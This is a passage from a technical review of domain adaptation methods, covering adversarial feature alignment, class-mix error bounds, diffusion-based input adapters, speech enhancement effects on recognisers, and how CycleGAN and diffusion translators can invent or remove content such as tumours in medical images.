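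The advantage was larger when they learned W from half of the classes and tested it on the other half, which had labels only in the source domain. ARC-t then beat the symmetric method by 7.1 to 9.2 points on three shifts, with the largest gap at 45.0% against 35.8%. So part of what the transform encoded about the domain change applied to new classes too. Asymmetry alone did not produce these gains, since a linear version of ARC-t scored between 1.0 point below and 3.6 points above the symmetric method, which used a kernel.

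### Shared and separate encoders

ARC-t starts from fixed features, whereas a deep network learns its own. Such a network can use one encoder for both domains or a separate one for the target.

The best-known method with a shared encoder is the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) of Ganin and colleagues. A classifier learns to predict labels from the features of source images, while a discriminator learns to tell source features from target features. Training changes the encoder to help the classifier and hinder the discriminator, so the encoder minimises

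label loss on source images − λ · discriminator's loss,

where λ sets the balance. If training succeeds, the features still reveal the class but no longer reveal the domain.

Tzeng, Saenko and colleagues (2017) proposed a one-sided alternative, ADDA, in *Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation*. They first train an encoder and a classifier on labelled source images, then freeze both. They use a copy of the encoder as the target encoder, M_t. A discriminator D estimates the probability that features came from the source, and they train M_t to minimise the average of −log D(M_t(x)) over target images. This moves the target features towards the source features, which stay fixed throughout. At test time, target images go through M_t and then through the frozen classifier.

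Tzeng and colleagues describe a trade-off between the two designs. A shared encoder has fewer parameters, and the labelled source images keep its features useful for classification, but one network must handle two kinds of image. A separate target encoder handles only target images but has no labels to keep its features useful for classification, so ADDA initializes it as a copy of the source encoder.

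The comparison uses three digit datasets. MNIST and USPS contain handwritten digits, and SVHN contains house numbers photographed in the street. The table gives accuracy on the target dataset.

| Source and target | No adaptation | DANN (shared encoder) | ADDA (separate encoder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST to USPS | 75.2% | 77.1% | 89.4% |
| USPS to MNIST | 57.1% | 73.0% | 90.1% |
| SVHN to MNIST | 60.1% | 73.9% | 76.0% |

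ADDA did better on all three, but it also trains the encoder with a different loss, so the improvement may not be due only to the separate encoders. *An In-Depth Analysis of Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation for Digit Classification* (Choi, Rodriguez and Young, 2024), a replication, found that ADDA helped on five of the six possible shifts between these sets. It raised accuracy by 0.9 to 25.8 points on those five and lowered it by 0.3 points on the sixth, the shift from USPS to SVHN.

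Choi and colleagues also sent source images through the target encoder. When the source was MNIST or USPS, accuracy fell by at most 1.1 points. But after adaptation from SVHN to MNIST, accuracy on SVHN fell from 86.9% to 36.6%. A system with separate encoders therefore needs each input's domain to choose the right encoder. ADDA also requires access to the encoder's weights.

On a harder shift, from colour photographs of furniture and other household objects to depth images, Tzeng and colleagues found that ADDA raised accuracy from 13.9% to 21.1%, compared with 46.8% for a network trained on labelled depth images. Accuracy on counters rose from 2.9% to 44.7%, but accuracy on pillows and nightstands fell, and three classes that the network had never recognised stayed at zero. The discriminator compares source and target features without regard to class, so the features can match better overall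 while accuracy on some classes falls.

### When the class mixes differ

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao et al., 2019) gives an example in which perfectly matched features make adaptation fail. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −0.5 belong to class 1. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 1.5 belong to class 1. A classifier that assigns class 1 to everything between −0.5 and 1.5 makes no mistakes in either domain.

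Suppose a transform adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input. Both domains then fill the interval from 0 to 1 evenly, so their marginal distributions match exactly. But class 1 is the upper half of the interval in the source and the lower half in the target. Any prediction at a given point is therefore right in one domain and wrong in the other, so the two error rates always add up to 100%, and reducing the source error raises the target error by the same amount.

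In that example both domains have the same class mix. When the mixes differ, matching the feature distributions perfectly guarantees errors. Suppose 50% of source inputs and 80% of target inputs are in the high class. If the features have identical distributions, any classifier predicts "high" for the same share q of inputs in both domains. Its source error is at least the difference between q and 50%, and its target error is at least the difference between q and 80%, so the two errors add up to at least 30 percentage points.

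Zhao and colleagues prove a bound for two classes that also covers partial matches:

ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ · (d(Y_S, Y_T) − d(Z_S, Z_T))².

Here ε_S and ε_T are the source and target errors, Y_S and Y_T are the class mixes, and Z_S and Z_T are the feature distributions. The Jensen-Shannon distance, d, runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The bound applies when the class mixes are at least as far apart as the feature distributions. It holds because a classifier cannot increase the distance between two distributions. If the feature distributions are closer together than the true class mixes, the predicted class mixes are also closer together than the true ones, so some predictions must be wrong.

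When the mixes are 50% and 80% and the features are identical, this bound is only 3.7 points. The counting argument gives a stronger result here, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is not always tight.

The problem remains when the source and target have separate transforms. Zhao and colleagues extend their theorem to this case, which includes ADDA. It also includes an input adapter, because leaving the source unchanged counts as a transform. In the sensor example, the frozen classifier labels half of the source readings high. If 80% of the target objects are high and the adapter reproduces the source distribution exactly, accuracy cannot exceed 70%. Subtracting the true offset avoids this limit because the adapted target distribution still differs from the source distribution.

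Zhao and colleagues then ran DANN on four shifts between digit datasets with different class proportions. Target accuracy rose in fewer than ten iterations and then declined slowly, while accuracy on the source training data kept rising. The decline fits the theory, but long training can reduce target accuracy for other reasons too.

In *Characterizing Datasets to Anticipate Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Performance for Radiographic Pneumonia Detection*, Hossain, Hasan and colleagues (2026) applied DANN to all 20 ordered pairs of five chest X-ray collections. The mean AUC was 0.830 without adaptation and 0.866 with it. But for DANN they report the highest AUC on the labelled target test images at any point in training. An owner without target labels cannot tell when this peak occurs, so results that use it are optimistic, and the owner should expect a smaller gain.

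One remedy is to match the features within each class, so that the class mix can differ. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) develops this approach. In the example with 80% high-class objects, one could first reweight the source to 80% as well, then match the target to it. That requires an estimate of the target's class mix, and a bad estimate would bring the problem back. DDA is less vulnerable to this problem because it does not match a whole batch of target images to the source.

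### The adapter's output as a third domain

Even when the class mix doesn't change, an adapter's output may not match the source closely enough. *Everything to the Synthetic*, which proposes tuning the classifier to a diffusion adapter's output, measured this mismatch by running DDA on ordinary ImageNet photographs, which had no shift to correct. With noise up to step 500 of 1,000, DDA's usual setting, the adapted images looked no different to people, but accuracy fell from 83.4% to 61.6% for the Swin-B classifier and from 83.9% to 65.1% for ConvNeXt-B.

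*Everything to the Synthetic* concludes that diffusion adapters move target images into a third, synthetic domain on which the classifier was not trained. Its method, Synthetic-Domain Alignment (SDA), also adapts the classifier to that domain.

1. A diffusion model that accepts class labels generates 50,000 images, spread equally over the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The labels come free, because the user chooses the class of each image.
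2. DDA's own diffusion model adds noise to these images and removes it, exactly as it will for test images.
3. A copy of the classifier trains on the results for 15 epochs, or passes through the data.
4. At test time, DDA adapts the test image. The original classifier predicts from the original image, the tuned copy predicts from the adapted one, and the system adds their class probabilities.

This is symmetric adaptation because both the target images and the classifier move to the synthetic domain. Training uses no target images, so the order and class mix of the target data cannot affect the tuned weights.

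The next table shows accuracy on the unshifted photographs after DDA, for several amounts of noise.

| Noise added up to step | Swin-B, original | Swin-B, tuned | ConvNeXt-B, original | ConvNeXt-B, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 61.6% | 67.6% | 65.1% | 70.6% |
| 700 | 55.7% | 65.0% | 60.3% | 67.4% |
| 1,000 | 38.5% | 48.4% | 41.5% | 50.7% |

At step 500, tuning the classifier recovers 6.0 points for Swin-B and 5.5 for ConvNeXt-B. Mismatch must have caused at least that much of the loss, because the images were unchanged and still contained the class information needed to recover it. The remaining losses are 15.8 and 13.3 points, respectively.

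*Everything to the Synthetic* attributes the drop to mismatch because the images show no visible loss of quality. But visible quality is weak evidence that their content is unchanged. ImageNet includes more than a hundred dog breeds, and a picture in which the breed has changed can still look like a normal photograph.

The effect of adding more noise suggests that lost content matters. For Swin-B, the loss remaining after tuning grows from 15.8 to 35.0 points between steps 500 and 1,000, while the amount tuning recovers grows only from 6.0 to 9.9. More noise hides more of the original detail, and the diffusion model replaces it with generated detail that may not match the original.

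Incomplete tuning could also explain part of the remaining loss. The classifier learned from generated images, which may lack some of the variety of real photographs. Generating more would probably not help, since going from 50,000 to 100,000 images made almost no difference on ImageNet-C. A better test would be to train a classifier on the real, labelled training photographs after passing them through DDA. If accuracy stayed near 68%, lost content would be the likely cause. *Everything to the Synthetic* does not include this experiment, but both causes probably contribute.

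### What tuning adds on shifted images

The table below compares DDA with SDA on ImageNet-C at severity 5. It includes a version that skips step 2 of the procedure and one that tunes on only 1,000 images, one per class.

| Classifier | DDA | SDA without step 2 | SDA, 1,000 images | SDA, 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 29.7% | 30.4% | 31.9% | 32.5% |
| Swin-T | 40.0% | 40.1% | 42.3% | 42.5% |
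| ConvNeXt-T | 44.2% | 44.6% | 45.5% | 47.0% |
| Swin-B | 44.5% | – | – | 47.4% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 49.4% | – | – | 51.9% |

SDA gains 2.5 to 2.9 points over DDA. Without step 2 the gain is at most 0.7 points, so tuning on synthetic images does little unless they come from the same adapter as the test images.

With one image per class, SDA keeps most of the gain on ResNet-50 and Swin-T and nearly half of it on ConvNeXt-T. A network can learn little about a class from a single image, so *Everything to the Synthetic* concludes that the classifier is mainly adapting to the synthetic domain. Preparing 1,000 images and tuning on them took about 12 minutes on eight A100 GPUs, compared with about nine hours for 50,000. *Everything to the Synthetic* also reports that tuning lowered performance on clean photographs by only 0.1 to 0.2 points.

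Tuning does not fix DDA's poor results on some corruptions. With ConvNeXt-B, SDA did worse than no adaptation on five of the 15 corruptions. Accuracy on fog was 51.5% without adaptation, 41.9% with DDA and 44.6% with SDA. On contrast loss, SDA scored 45.4%, below both DDA (48.1%) and the unadapted classifier (52.0%).

The same paper tested LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, by asking it to choose the right class from four options. After tuning on ordinary ImageNet photographs, LLaVA answered 91.2% of the ImageNet-C questions correctly. Adding DDA left this average unchanged because gains on noise cancelled losses elsewhere. Accuracy rose from 86.8% to 92.4% on Gaussian noise but fell from 89.5% to 75.8% on contrast loss. Tuning LLaVA on DDA's output instead of the ordinary photographs raised the average to 93.6%.

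SDA also did well when the order and balance of the test data varied. The UniTTA benchmark has 12 settings that differ in whether the classes and corruptions arrive in random order and in equal numbers. With ResNet-50, SDA averaged 31.6% accuracy and DDA 29.3%. The best of ten model adaptation methods, also called UniTTA, averaged 30.3%. Tent, another of the ten, averaged 4.2%, below the unadapted classifier's 18.3%.

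Among the individual settings, SDA scored highest in five and UniTTA in six. In the remaining one, where classes were balanced and randomly ordered and corruptions came one at a time, ROID, which adapts the model, reached 39.3% and SDA 32.4%. As with Tent and DDA, model adaptation is better when the target data arrive in a convenient form.

### When cleaning the input hurts a strong model

LLaVA gained nothing on average from DDA alone, and speech recognition offers more direct evidence that strong models may not need an adapter. The usual input adapter for noisy speech is an enhancer, a program that removes background noise from a recording. Researchers usually measure recognition errors by the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken.

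Chondhekar, Murukuri and colleagues (2025), in *When De-noising Hurts*, added three kinds of noise at three levels to 500 recordings of mock medical consultations. They passed each version through one enhancer, MetricGAN+, and had four recent recognisers transcribe the recordings with and without enhancement. Enhancement raised the error rate in all 40 combinations of recogniser and condition, including those without added noise, by between 1.1 and 46.6 percentage points. With loud background noise, for example, Whisper's error rate rose from 8.8% to 25.8%.

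The choice of enhancer accounts for some of this. *Where Speech Enhancement Hurts Recognition* (Huo, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) tested six enhancers with Whisper on another set of noisy speech. All six improved three standard measures of audio quality, but five raised the error rate. MetricGAN+ raised it from 6.5% to 10.6%, while the best enhancer lowered it to 6.1%. A uniform failure with MetricGAN+ is therefore poor evidence that every enhancer would fail.

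de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026), in *Too Good to Be True*, gave the same enhanced recordings to weak and strong recognisers and to 20 people. The table gives word accuracy, which is 100% minus the word error rate, for two of their five enhancers. NCSN++M predicts the clean speech directly, and SGMSE+ is a diffusion model.

| Listener | Noisy speech | After NCSN++M | After SGMSE+ |
|---|---|---|---|
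| QuartzNet | 58.2% | 71.2% | 59.7% |
| wav2vec2 | 70.2% | 81.1% | 68.5% |
| Whisper Large v3 Turbo | 94.1% | 91.4% | 77.9% |
| Parakeet TDT v2 | 95.0% | 89.8% | 73.4% |
| People | 85.6% | 81.2% | 69.0% |

NCSN++M raised the word accuracy of the two weaker recognisers by 11 to 13 points but lowered it for the two stronger ones, Whisper and Parakeet, and for human listeners. The test used only 30 recordings, but every enhancer made Whisper and Parakeet less accurate. De Oliveira and colleagues suggest that these models were trained on plenty of noisy speech but little speech with the distortions that enhancers leave behind. If so, noisy speech is already part of their source domain, and enhancement moves it out. SGMSE+ scored best on an automatic measure of sound quality but had the lowest word accuracy for almost every listener.

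A weaker correction sometimes helps where a full one does not. An enhancer typically multiplies the strength of each frequency at each moment by a factor A. Huo and colleagues replaced A with A^α, where α = 0 leaves the recording unchanged and α = 1 applies the full correction. For example, if the enhancer would cut a sound to 10% of its strength, α = 0.25 cuts it only to 56%.

The enhancer and the recognisers stayed frozen while α varied. The error rate of wav2vec 2.0 fell from 17.1% to 10.2% at α = 0.85. Whisper's fell from 6.4% to 5.6% at α = 0.25, but was 6.5% with the full correction. These α values were the best on the test recordings themselves, so a recogniser's owner would need separate labelled recordings to choose α.

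In other tests, too, the effect depended on the recording and the recogniser. In *Downstream-Task-Aware Unified Source Separation* (2026), standard enhancement worsened Japanese speech recognition on the three easiest kinds of noise, mainly when the speech was louder than the noise. In *Navigating Speech Enhancement for Real-Time MRI* (2026), which used speech recorded inside noisy scanners, one enhancer lowered the error rate in 11 of 15 comparisons. Another enhancer raised the error rate of Qwen3, a recent recogniser, from 6.3% to 10.0% on one set of recordings.

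### Choosing what to change

The first choice is whether to adapt at all, which depends on how accurate the frozen model already is on the shifted inputs. Its accuracy on unshifted photographs after adaptation gives a rough ceiling for how well it can do with the adapter. ConvNeXt-B classifies only 65.1% of clean photographs correctly after DDA, so DDA's output is unlikely to help on shifts where the model already exceeds that accuracy. On the brightened images in ImageNet-C, ConvNeXt-B scores 75.1% without adaptation and 71.0% with DDA, even though DDA also uses the prediction for the original image. Leaving the input unchanged is the better choice there, as it often is for a speech recogniser trained on noisy recordings.

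If the frozen model performs poorly on the shifted inputs, the remedy often depends on whether its owner is allowed to retrain it. An owner who cannot retrain the model, or lacks the resources to retest it, can only change the input. For example, *Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs* (2026) places a restoration network between a robot's camera and the large model that controls its movements.

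Freezing the classifier does not limit accuracy in principle, because an adapter could classify each target input perfectly and then pass the frozen classifier a stock photograph of that class. The difficulty is learning a good adapter without target labels. SF-FPA's test on activity data showed that retraining the encoder as well does not remove this difficulty.

When a shift is reversible, such as a known tint, changing only the test side is better, because retraining would take more compute without improving accuracy. When a shift destroys information, changing both sides can help more. For instance, blur removes texture that a classifier may rely on. Retraining on blurred source images can make the classifier use shape instead, whereas an adapter would have to fill in texture that the image no longer contains.

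Access to source data limits which two-sided methods are possible. DANN and retraining on colour-calibrated slides both need labelled source images. SDA's tuning stage doesn't need them if suitable diffusion models are available. Replacing SDA's image generator with Stable Diffusion XL, which was trained on web images, gave the same 51.9% with ConvNeXt-B. But the diffusion model inside DDA had still been trained on ImageNet photographs.

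The number of targets matters because some methods must train a new network for each one. Hossain and colleagues had to train 20 networks with DANN, one for each pair of X-ray collections, but only five without adaptation. ADDA likewise needs a new encoder for each target. A fixed common domain, such as a standard colour space or the output of one diffusion model, avoids this repeated training. SDA tunes each classifier once and uses it for all 15 corruptions.

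An owner also has to weigh the compute needed for training against the compute needed for each prediction. SDA still runs DDA on every test image, which would keep one graphics card busy for 156 days per million images at the 13.5 seconds per image that Gao and colleagues measured. Retraining the classifier to work without an adapter is likely to take less compute at that scale, but a ready-made adapter takes less for a few hundred images from a scanner that will soon leave service.

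A few hundred labelled target inputs are enough to compare the options directly. The owner can run the frozen classifier alone, the frozen classifier with an adapter, and a tuned classifier with the same adapter on the same inputs. If exactly one of two options is correct on 10% of 400 inputs, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is about 1.6 percentage points. With a separate sample of 400 for each option, it could be as high as 3.5. The owner should also compare accuracy class by class, because average accuracy can rise while accuracy on some classes falls, as it did on pillows and nightstands with ADDA.

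## How adapted inputs acquire false content

An adapter can reproduce the source distribution exactly and still give the classifier inputs with false content. This can happen even when the test inputs have lost no information, as with the sensor that reads 1.5 too high.

### The mirror map

The correct adapter for this sensor is a(x) = x − 1.5. The adapter a(x) = −(x − 1.5) subtracts the same offset and then flips the sign, so low-class objects end up around +1 and high-class objects around −1. If the classes are equally common, this adapter also reproduces the source distribution exactly, because that distribution is symmetric about zero. But its accuracy is 2.3%, the same as with the sensor wired backwards.

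Matching is ambiguous because more than one map turns the target distribution into the source distribution, and comparing the two distributions is not enough to identify the right one.

An uneven class mix does not remove the ambiguity. Suppose 90% of objects are high-class in both domains. The mirror map would then put 90% of readings around −1, so its output would no longer match the source. But a curved map that reverses the rank order, so that the highest target reading becomes the lowest source reading, still matches exactly. With this map, the classifier labels 78.2% of objects correctly but gets practically every low-class object wrong.

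### Matching a source with a different class mix

Now suppose the source is balanced but 90% of target objects are high-class. An engineer who matches the averages then subtracts 2.3 instead of 1.5. The table compares this correction with others.

| Correction | Accuracy | Low class | High class |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.6% | 15.9% | 100.0% |
| Subtract 1.5 (the true offset) | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
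| Subtract 2.3 (averages match) | 69.0% | 100.0% | 65.5% |
| Match the whole distribution, keeping the order | 60.0% | 100.0% | 55.6% |

Matching the averages is much worse than leaving the inputs unchanged. Matching the whole distribution is even worse, because reproducing a balanced source requires giving 40% of all objects low-class readings even though they are high-class.

With images, the equivalent is to draw features of one class on an example of another. *Semantically Robust Unpaired Image Translation for Data with Unmatched Semantics Statistics* (2020) calls this semantics flipping. It argues that when the content of two image collections differs, a translator must turn some content into something else to match their statistics. The results may look reasonable, and they will score well on metrics that compare the two distributions.

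Restricting the adapter helps with ambiguous matching but not necessarily with a wrong class mix. For example, an adapter that can only subtract a constant cannot produce the mirror map, but it can still subtract 2.3 in response to a wrong class mix.

### CycleGAN

The same difficulties arise with image translators, whose maps are far more flexible. *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park and colleagues, 2017) introduced CycleGAN, which learns to translate between two collections of images without paired images of the same scene. It can, for instance, turn horses into zebras in photographs. Used as an input adapter, it would translate target images x into images that resemble source images y.

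CycleGAN trains two translators, G from x to y and F from y to x. It also trains a discriminator for each collection. The discriminator D for the y images outputs the probability that an image is real, and the adversarial loss is

L_GAN(G, D) = E_y[log D(y)] + E_x[log(1 − D(G(x)))],

where E is an average over the images. Training changes D to increase this quantity and G to decrease it, so G learns to produce images that D cannot distinguish from real ones. F and its discriminator have a matching loss.

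Zhu and colleagues recognised that infinitely many maps produce the same output distribution, so they added a cycle consistency loss:

L_cyc(G, F) = E_x‖F(G(x)) − x‖₁ + E_y‖G(F(y)) − y‖₁.

The norm ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences between pixels. The loss L_cyc is low if translating an image and then translating it back returns the original. The full objective is the sum of the two adversarial losses and λ · L_cyc, with λ = 10 in the experiments.

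Cycle consistency only requires that F undo G. In the sensor example, let G(x) = 1.5 − x, which is the mirror map, and let F(y) = 1.5 − y. Then

F(G(x)) = 1.5 − (1.5 − x) = x,

so the cycle loss is zero. The adversarial losses are also at their best possible values, because both output distributions match. The cycle loss does not prevent errors from a wrong class mix either. Subtracting 2.3 and adding it back gives zero cycle loss, and so does the order-preserving map that scored 60.0%, if F is its inverse. The cycle loss penalises a translator that turns different inputs into the same output, but not one that swaps their meanings reversibly.

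Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen (2020), in *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle homogeneous space*, prove this in general. Let φ be a reversible map that rearranges the x images without changing their distribution. If G and F have zero loss, applying φ before G and undoing it after F gives another pair with zero loss. Any two zero-loss pairs are related by exactly one such φ. They also show that such rearrangements exist for any distribution with a continuous part, which real images have because size and lighting vary continuously.

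Moriakov and colleagues trained CycleGAN to translate MNIST digits into MNIST digits to see whether it would learn to exchange them. It did, turning 2s into 6s and 6s into 2s, for example, although the natural solution is to leave every image alone. The network had no direct connections from input to output, which makes copying an image harder. They suspect that network design, not the loss, usually prevents such exchanges.

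A common remedy is an identity loss, which penalises G and F for changing their inputs. In the sensor example, the correct adapter changes readings by 1.5 on average and the mirror map by about 2.2, so the correct adapter incurs the smaller penalty. But if the offset were 5, both maps would change readings by 5 on average and incur practically the same penalty, so the loss is least useful when the domains are very different.

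Moriakov and colleagues found that the identity loss only partly helped on brain scans too. They flipped CycleGAN's translated scans left to right and compared the loss before and after. Without the identity loss, flipping raised the total loss only from 0.83 to 1.01, although it made the images much less like the true scans. With an identity weight of 10, flipping raised the loss from 0.46 to 2.31. But higher weights did not consistently bring the unflipped translations closer to the true scans. Moriakov and colleagues advise against using CycleGAN between very different domains in critical tasks such as medical imaging.

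### Information hidden in the output

A translated image can lose visible content and still satisfy the cycle loss. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. In one photograph, a white roof had black dots. The generated map showed the roof as plain grey, but the photograph reconstructed from that map had the dots in the right places.

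The map contained the missing details in a fine-grained signal too faint for people to see. Maps do not show roof colours or individual trees, so many photographs fit the same map, and without a hidden signal the translation could not be reversed exactly. The signal could develop because the two translators are trained together, so F can learn to decode whatever G adds.

Chu and colleagues confirmed this by adding noise to the generated maps. Noise of about three brightness levels out of 256 changed the reconstruction almost as much as any amount of noise could. Compressing the map as a JPEG also destroyed the reconstruction.

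A low cycle loss is weak evidence that an adapter preserved the information the classifier needs. An adapter could remove a tumour from the visible image but encode it in a faint signal that the reverse mapping, F, uses to restore it perfectly. The frozen classifier never learned to read that signal, so it would miss the tumour.

### When translation is identifiable

Translation is identifiable if the correct map is the only solution to the training criterion. Matching the two distributions does not guarantee this, so researchers have looked for the smallest amount of extra information needed to guarantee it.

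One approach matches several groups of images separately. In the sensor example, an engineer could match low-class target readings to low-class source readings and do the same for the high class. Matching each class separately rules out the mirror map, and the class mix no longer matters. *Diversified Flow Matching with Translation Identifiability* (2025) extends this approach to flow matching, a family of generative models related to diffusion. But the approach requires knowing which group every training example belongs to in both domains, and an owner with unlabelled target data usually doesn't know this.

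*Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment* (Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single pair of examples showing the same thing in both domains can be enough. Suppose an object reads −0.9 on the old sensor and 0.6 on the new one. Subtracting 1.5 from the new reading correctly gives −0.9, while the mirror map gives +0.9. One such object is enough to reject the mirror map, unless its old reading is exactly zero, where the two maps agree.

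With many pixels, there are many more ways to rearrange the data, so the theorem also requires the true map to be sparse. Each input value must affect only some of the output values, in a pattern that distinguishes its influence from that of the other inputs. The goal of training is then to find the map with the fewest such influences among those that match both the distribution and the pair.

The experiments used two tasks that are easy to get wrong by matching alone. One was to rotate digits by 90 degrees, and the other was to turn outline drawings of shoes into rotated photographs. The table gives the average error against the correct image, using a different measure for each task.

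| Method | Extra information | Digits | Shoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | None | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| DIMENSION | A group label for every image | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Shrestha and colleagues | 1 pair for digits, 10 for shoes | 0.20 | 0.32 |

A handful of pairs therefore worked about as well as labels for every image. The rotated digits suit the theory unusually well, because each output pixel depends on exactly one input pixel. The shoe images needed ten pairs, which Shrestha and colleagues attribute to imperfect training and a map that is only approximately sparse. Their theorem also assumes unlimited data and an exact pair, and they list noisy pairs as an open problem. An owner who still has both scanners could obtain pairs by scanning the same slides on each.

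The theorem solves the problem of ambiguous matching but not that of differing class mixes. It assumes that a reversible map turns one distribution exactly into the other, which implies that both have the same class mix. If the mixes differ, the correct map does not match the distributions exactly, so a method that requires an exact match will rule it out.

Other methods therefore relax the match. Eyring, Klein and colleagues (2023), in *Unbalancedness in Neural Monge Maps Improves Unpaired Domain Translation*, let the translator give some examples more weight than others and found that this better preserved the relevant features of images. *Light Unbalanced Optimal Transport* (2023) tests the idea by translating portraits of adults into portraits of young people while trying to preserve each person's sex. Methods that required an exact match produced young faces very well but changed the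 person's sex more often than the relaxed methods did. The relaxed methods need a setting for how much mismatch to allow, and an owner who does not know the target's class mix has little basis for choosing it.

### Adding and removing tumours

Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, showed that a wrong class mix can introduce false features into translated medical images. They trained networks to translate brain scans from Flair to T1, two types of MRI image that show the same tissue with different contrast. For an input adapter, Flair would be the target domain and T1 the source.

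Their data were 1,700 image slices from a public set of synthetic brain scans, half of them with a tumour. They used 1,400 slices to build training sets and kept 300 for testing, 53% of which had a tumour. The training sets had 11 different proportions of tumour slices, from 0% to 100%. With three training losses for each proportion, this made 33 models:

- **CycleGAN** had unpaired images. Its Flair images were always half healthy and half with tumours, and only the proportion among the T1 images varied.
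- **The conditional GAN** had paired images. Its discriminator received the Flair image together with a real or generated T1 image, so it could check whether the two belonged together. The tumour proportion was the same on both sides.
- **The L1 model** had the same paired images but no discriminator. Its loss was the average absolute difference between each generated pixel and the true one.

A separate classifier labelled each translated test slice as healthy or showing a tumour. Its accuracy on the test set was 80%. Cohen and colleagues also measured the pixel error between the translated slices and the true T1 slices.

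CycleGAN changed the apparent diagnosis most. As a larger share of its T1 training images showed tumours, the classifier detected tumours in more of the translated test slices, whether or not the originals had one. CycleGAN removed tumours from images of patients who had them when all the T1 training images were healthy, and added tumours to images of healthy brains when all the training images showed tumours.

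The conditional GAN gave more stable diagnoses, but its pixel error changed with the tumour proportion. In the example images, tumours grew as the proportion rose. This happened even in some slices that the classifier labelled correctly for all 33 models, so a correct label did not guarantee a faithful image.

The L1 model was the most consistent. It failed clearly only when it had trained without any tumours and then had to translate a slice with one. A model trained only on tumour slices could still translate healthy ones, which Cohen and colleagues explain by noting that a slice with a tumour also contains plenty of healthy tissue to learn from.

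They call their example a caricature, and its extreme proportions make the effect look larger than it would in most hospitals. The classifier mislabeled one slice in five, so its label for any single slice is weak evidence. These errors alone would not produce a steady trend across CycleGAN models, but the classifier may also have been affected by flaws in the translated images. Each setting had only one model, so some of the variation may be due to chance in training.

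The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the loss. CycleGAN had unpaired images and a mismatch between its Flair and T1 collections. The other two had paired images and no mismatch, so some of their advantage must come from better data. But the experiment supports the main claim by showing that a translator can add or remove a tumour to match its training images.

Cohen and colleagues object to doctors using translated images for diagnosis without proper tools to verify the translation, but not to using the images as extra training data for another model. Developers can test that model on real, labelled images before using it, whereas a doctor who reads a translated scan has only that scan. An adapter in front of a frozen classifier is closer to the diagnostic case, because each patient's result depends directly on the altered image.

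### Filling gaps with what was common

Adapted inputs can also acquire false content because the target input has lost the information needed to restore the true content. A generative adapter fills in the missing content using its prior, which is what it learned from the source data about how often different features occur.

Suppose that 2% of source images show a small lesion, and that a new scanner blurs the area where lesions appear. Some blurred images retain a faint mark, which is ten times as likely with a lesion as without one. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a lesion given the mark are 10 × 0.02/0.98, or about 0.20, which corresponds to a probability of 17%. An adapter that samples restored images in proportion to their probability will draw a lesion in 17% of the marked images, while an adapter that always produces the most probable image will never draw a lesion.

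Suppose the new scanner belongs to a specialist clinic where 30% of patients have a lesion. The same calculation gives an 81% probability that a patient with a marked image has a lesion, but the adapter still uses the source's 2% lesion rate. It produces an image without a lesion for 83% of the marked patients, even though most of them have a lesion. A condition that never appeared in the source has a prior probability of zero, so an ideal adapter of this kind would never produce it, however strong the mark.

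The restored image is consistent with the blurred one, so comparing the two may not reveal the error. *HalluGen* (Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes false content that contradicts the measurement from false content that agrees with it. Finding the second kind requires the true image or outside knowledge.

In *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026) reduced the resolution of a CT scan fourfold and used a GAN to restore it. The restored scan showed two loops of bowel where the original had one continuous loop, and a plaque-like structure that did not exist. These changes became clear only on comparison with the original, whereas the streaks caused by a metal implant are easy to recognise as errors.

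### Diffusion translators

Newer translators based on diffusion models make similar errors. In *GANs vs. Diffusion Models for virtual staining with the HER2match dataset* (2025), GANs and diffusion models converted images of ordinary pathology slides into images of slides stained for HER2, a protein whose level guides breast cancer treatment. Both produced realistic images, but neither consistently gave the right level of staining.

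In *Tackling Structural Hallucination in Image Translation with Local Diffusion*, Kim, Jin and colleagues (2024) trained a diffusion model to translate MRI scans of healthy brains and then gave it scans with tumours. The model often turned the tumours into healthy tissue. When a segmentation program outlined the tumours in the translated scans, its outlines had a Dice score of only 0.194, on a scale from 0 (no overlap with the true outlines) to 1 (a perfect match).

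Kim and colleagues raised the Dice score to 0.590 without training the model further. They used a separate detector to find the unfamiliar region, generated that region and the rest of the brain separately, and then merged them. The input must therefore have contained at least part of the tumour information, and the prior overrode it rather than merely filling a gap.

The same method helped on photographs of industrial parts with defects such as broken leads. A defect-checking program was right 58.4% of the time after an ordinary diffusion model doubled the photographs' resolution, compared with 85.0% when the method generated the unfamiliar regions separately.

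Kim and colleagues also located the stage at which the errors arise by adding different amounts of noise to the true scan and letting the model denoise it. The model preserved the tumour well when there was little noise, but often replaced it when the noise was heavier. Diffusion settles the broad structure of an image before its details, so a tumour lost early is unlikely to return. This fits the results for DDA on unshifted photographs, where accuracy fell as noise increased.

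In *Regression is all you need for medical image translation*, Rassmann, Kügler and colleagues (2025) found invented content even with paired scans, which rule out ambiguous matching. SynDiff, an earlier diffusion translator, added white-matter lesions to brain scans. Their own diffusion model, YODA, invented organ shapes and textures when it translated pelvic MRI scans into CT.

Averaging several of YODA's outputs for the same patient made the invented shapes and textures fade. Detail that changes between runs on the same input must come from the random numbers and the prior. Detail that stays the same is not necessarily true, however, because a model could replace tumours with healthy tissue in every run.

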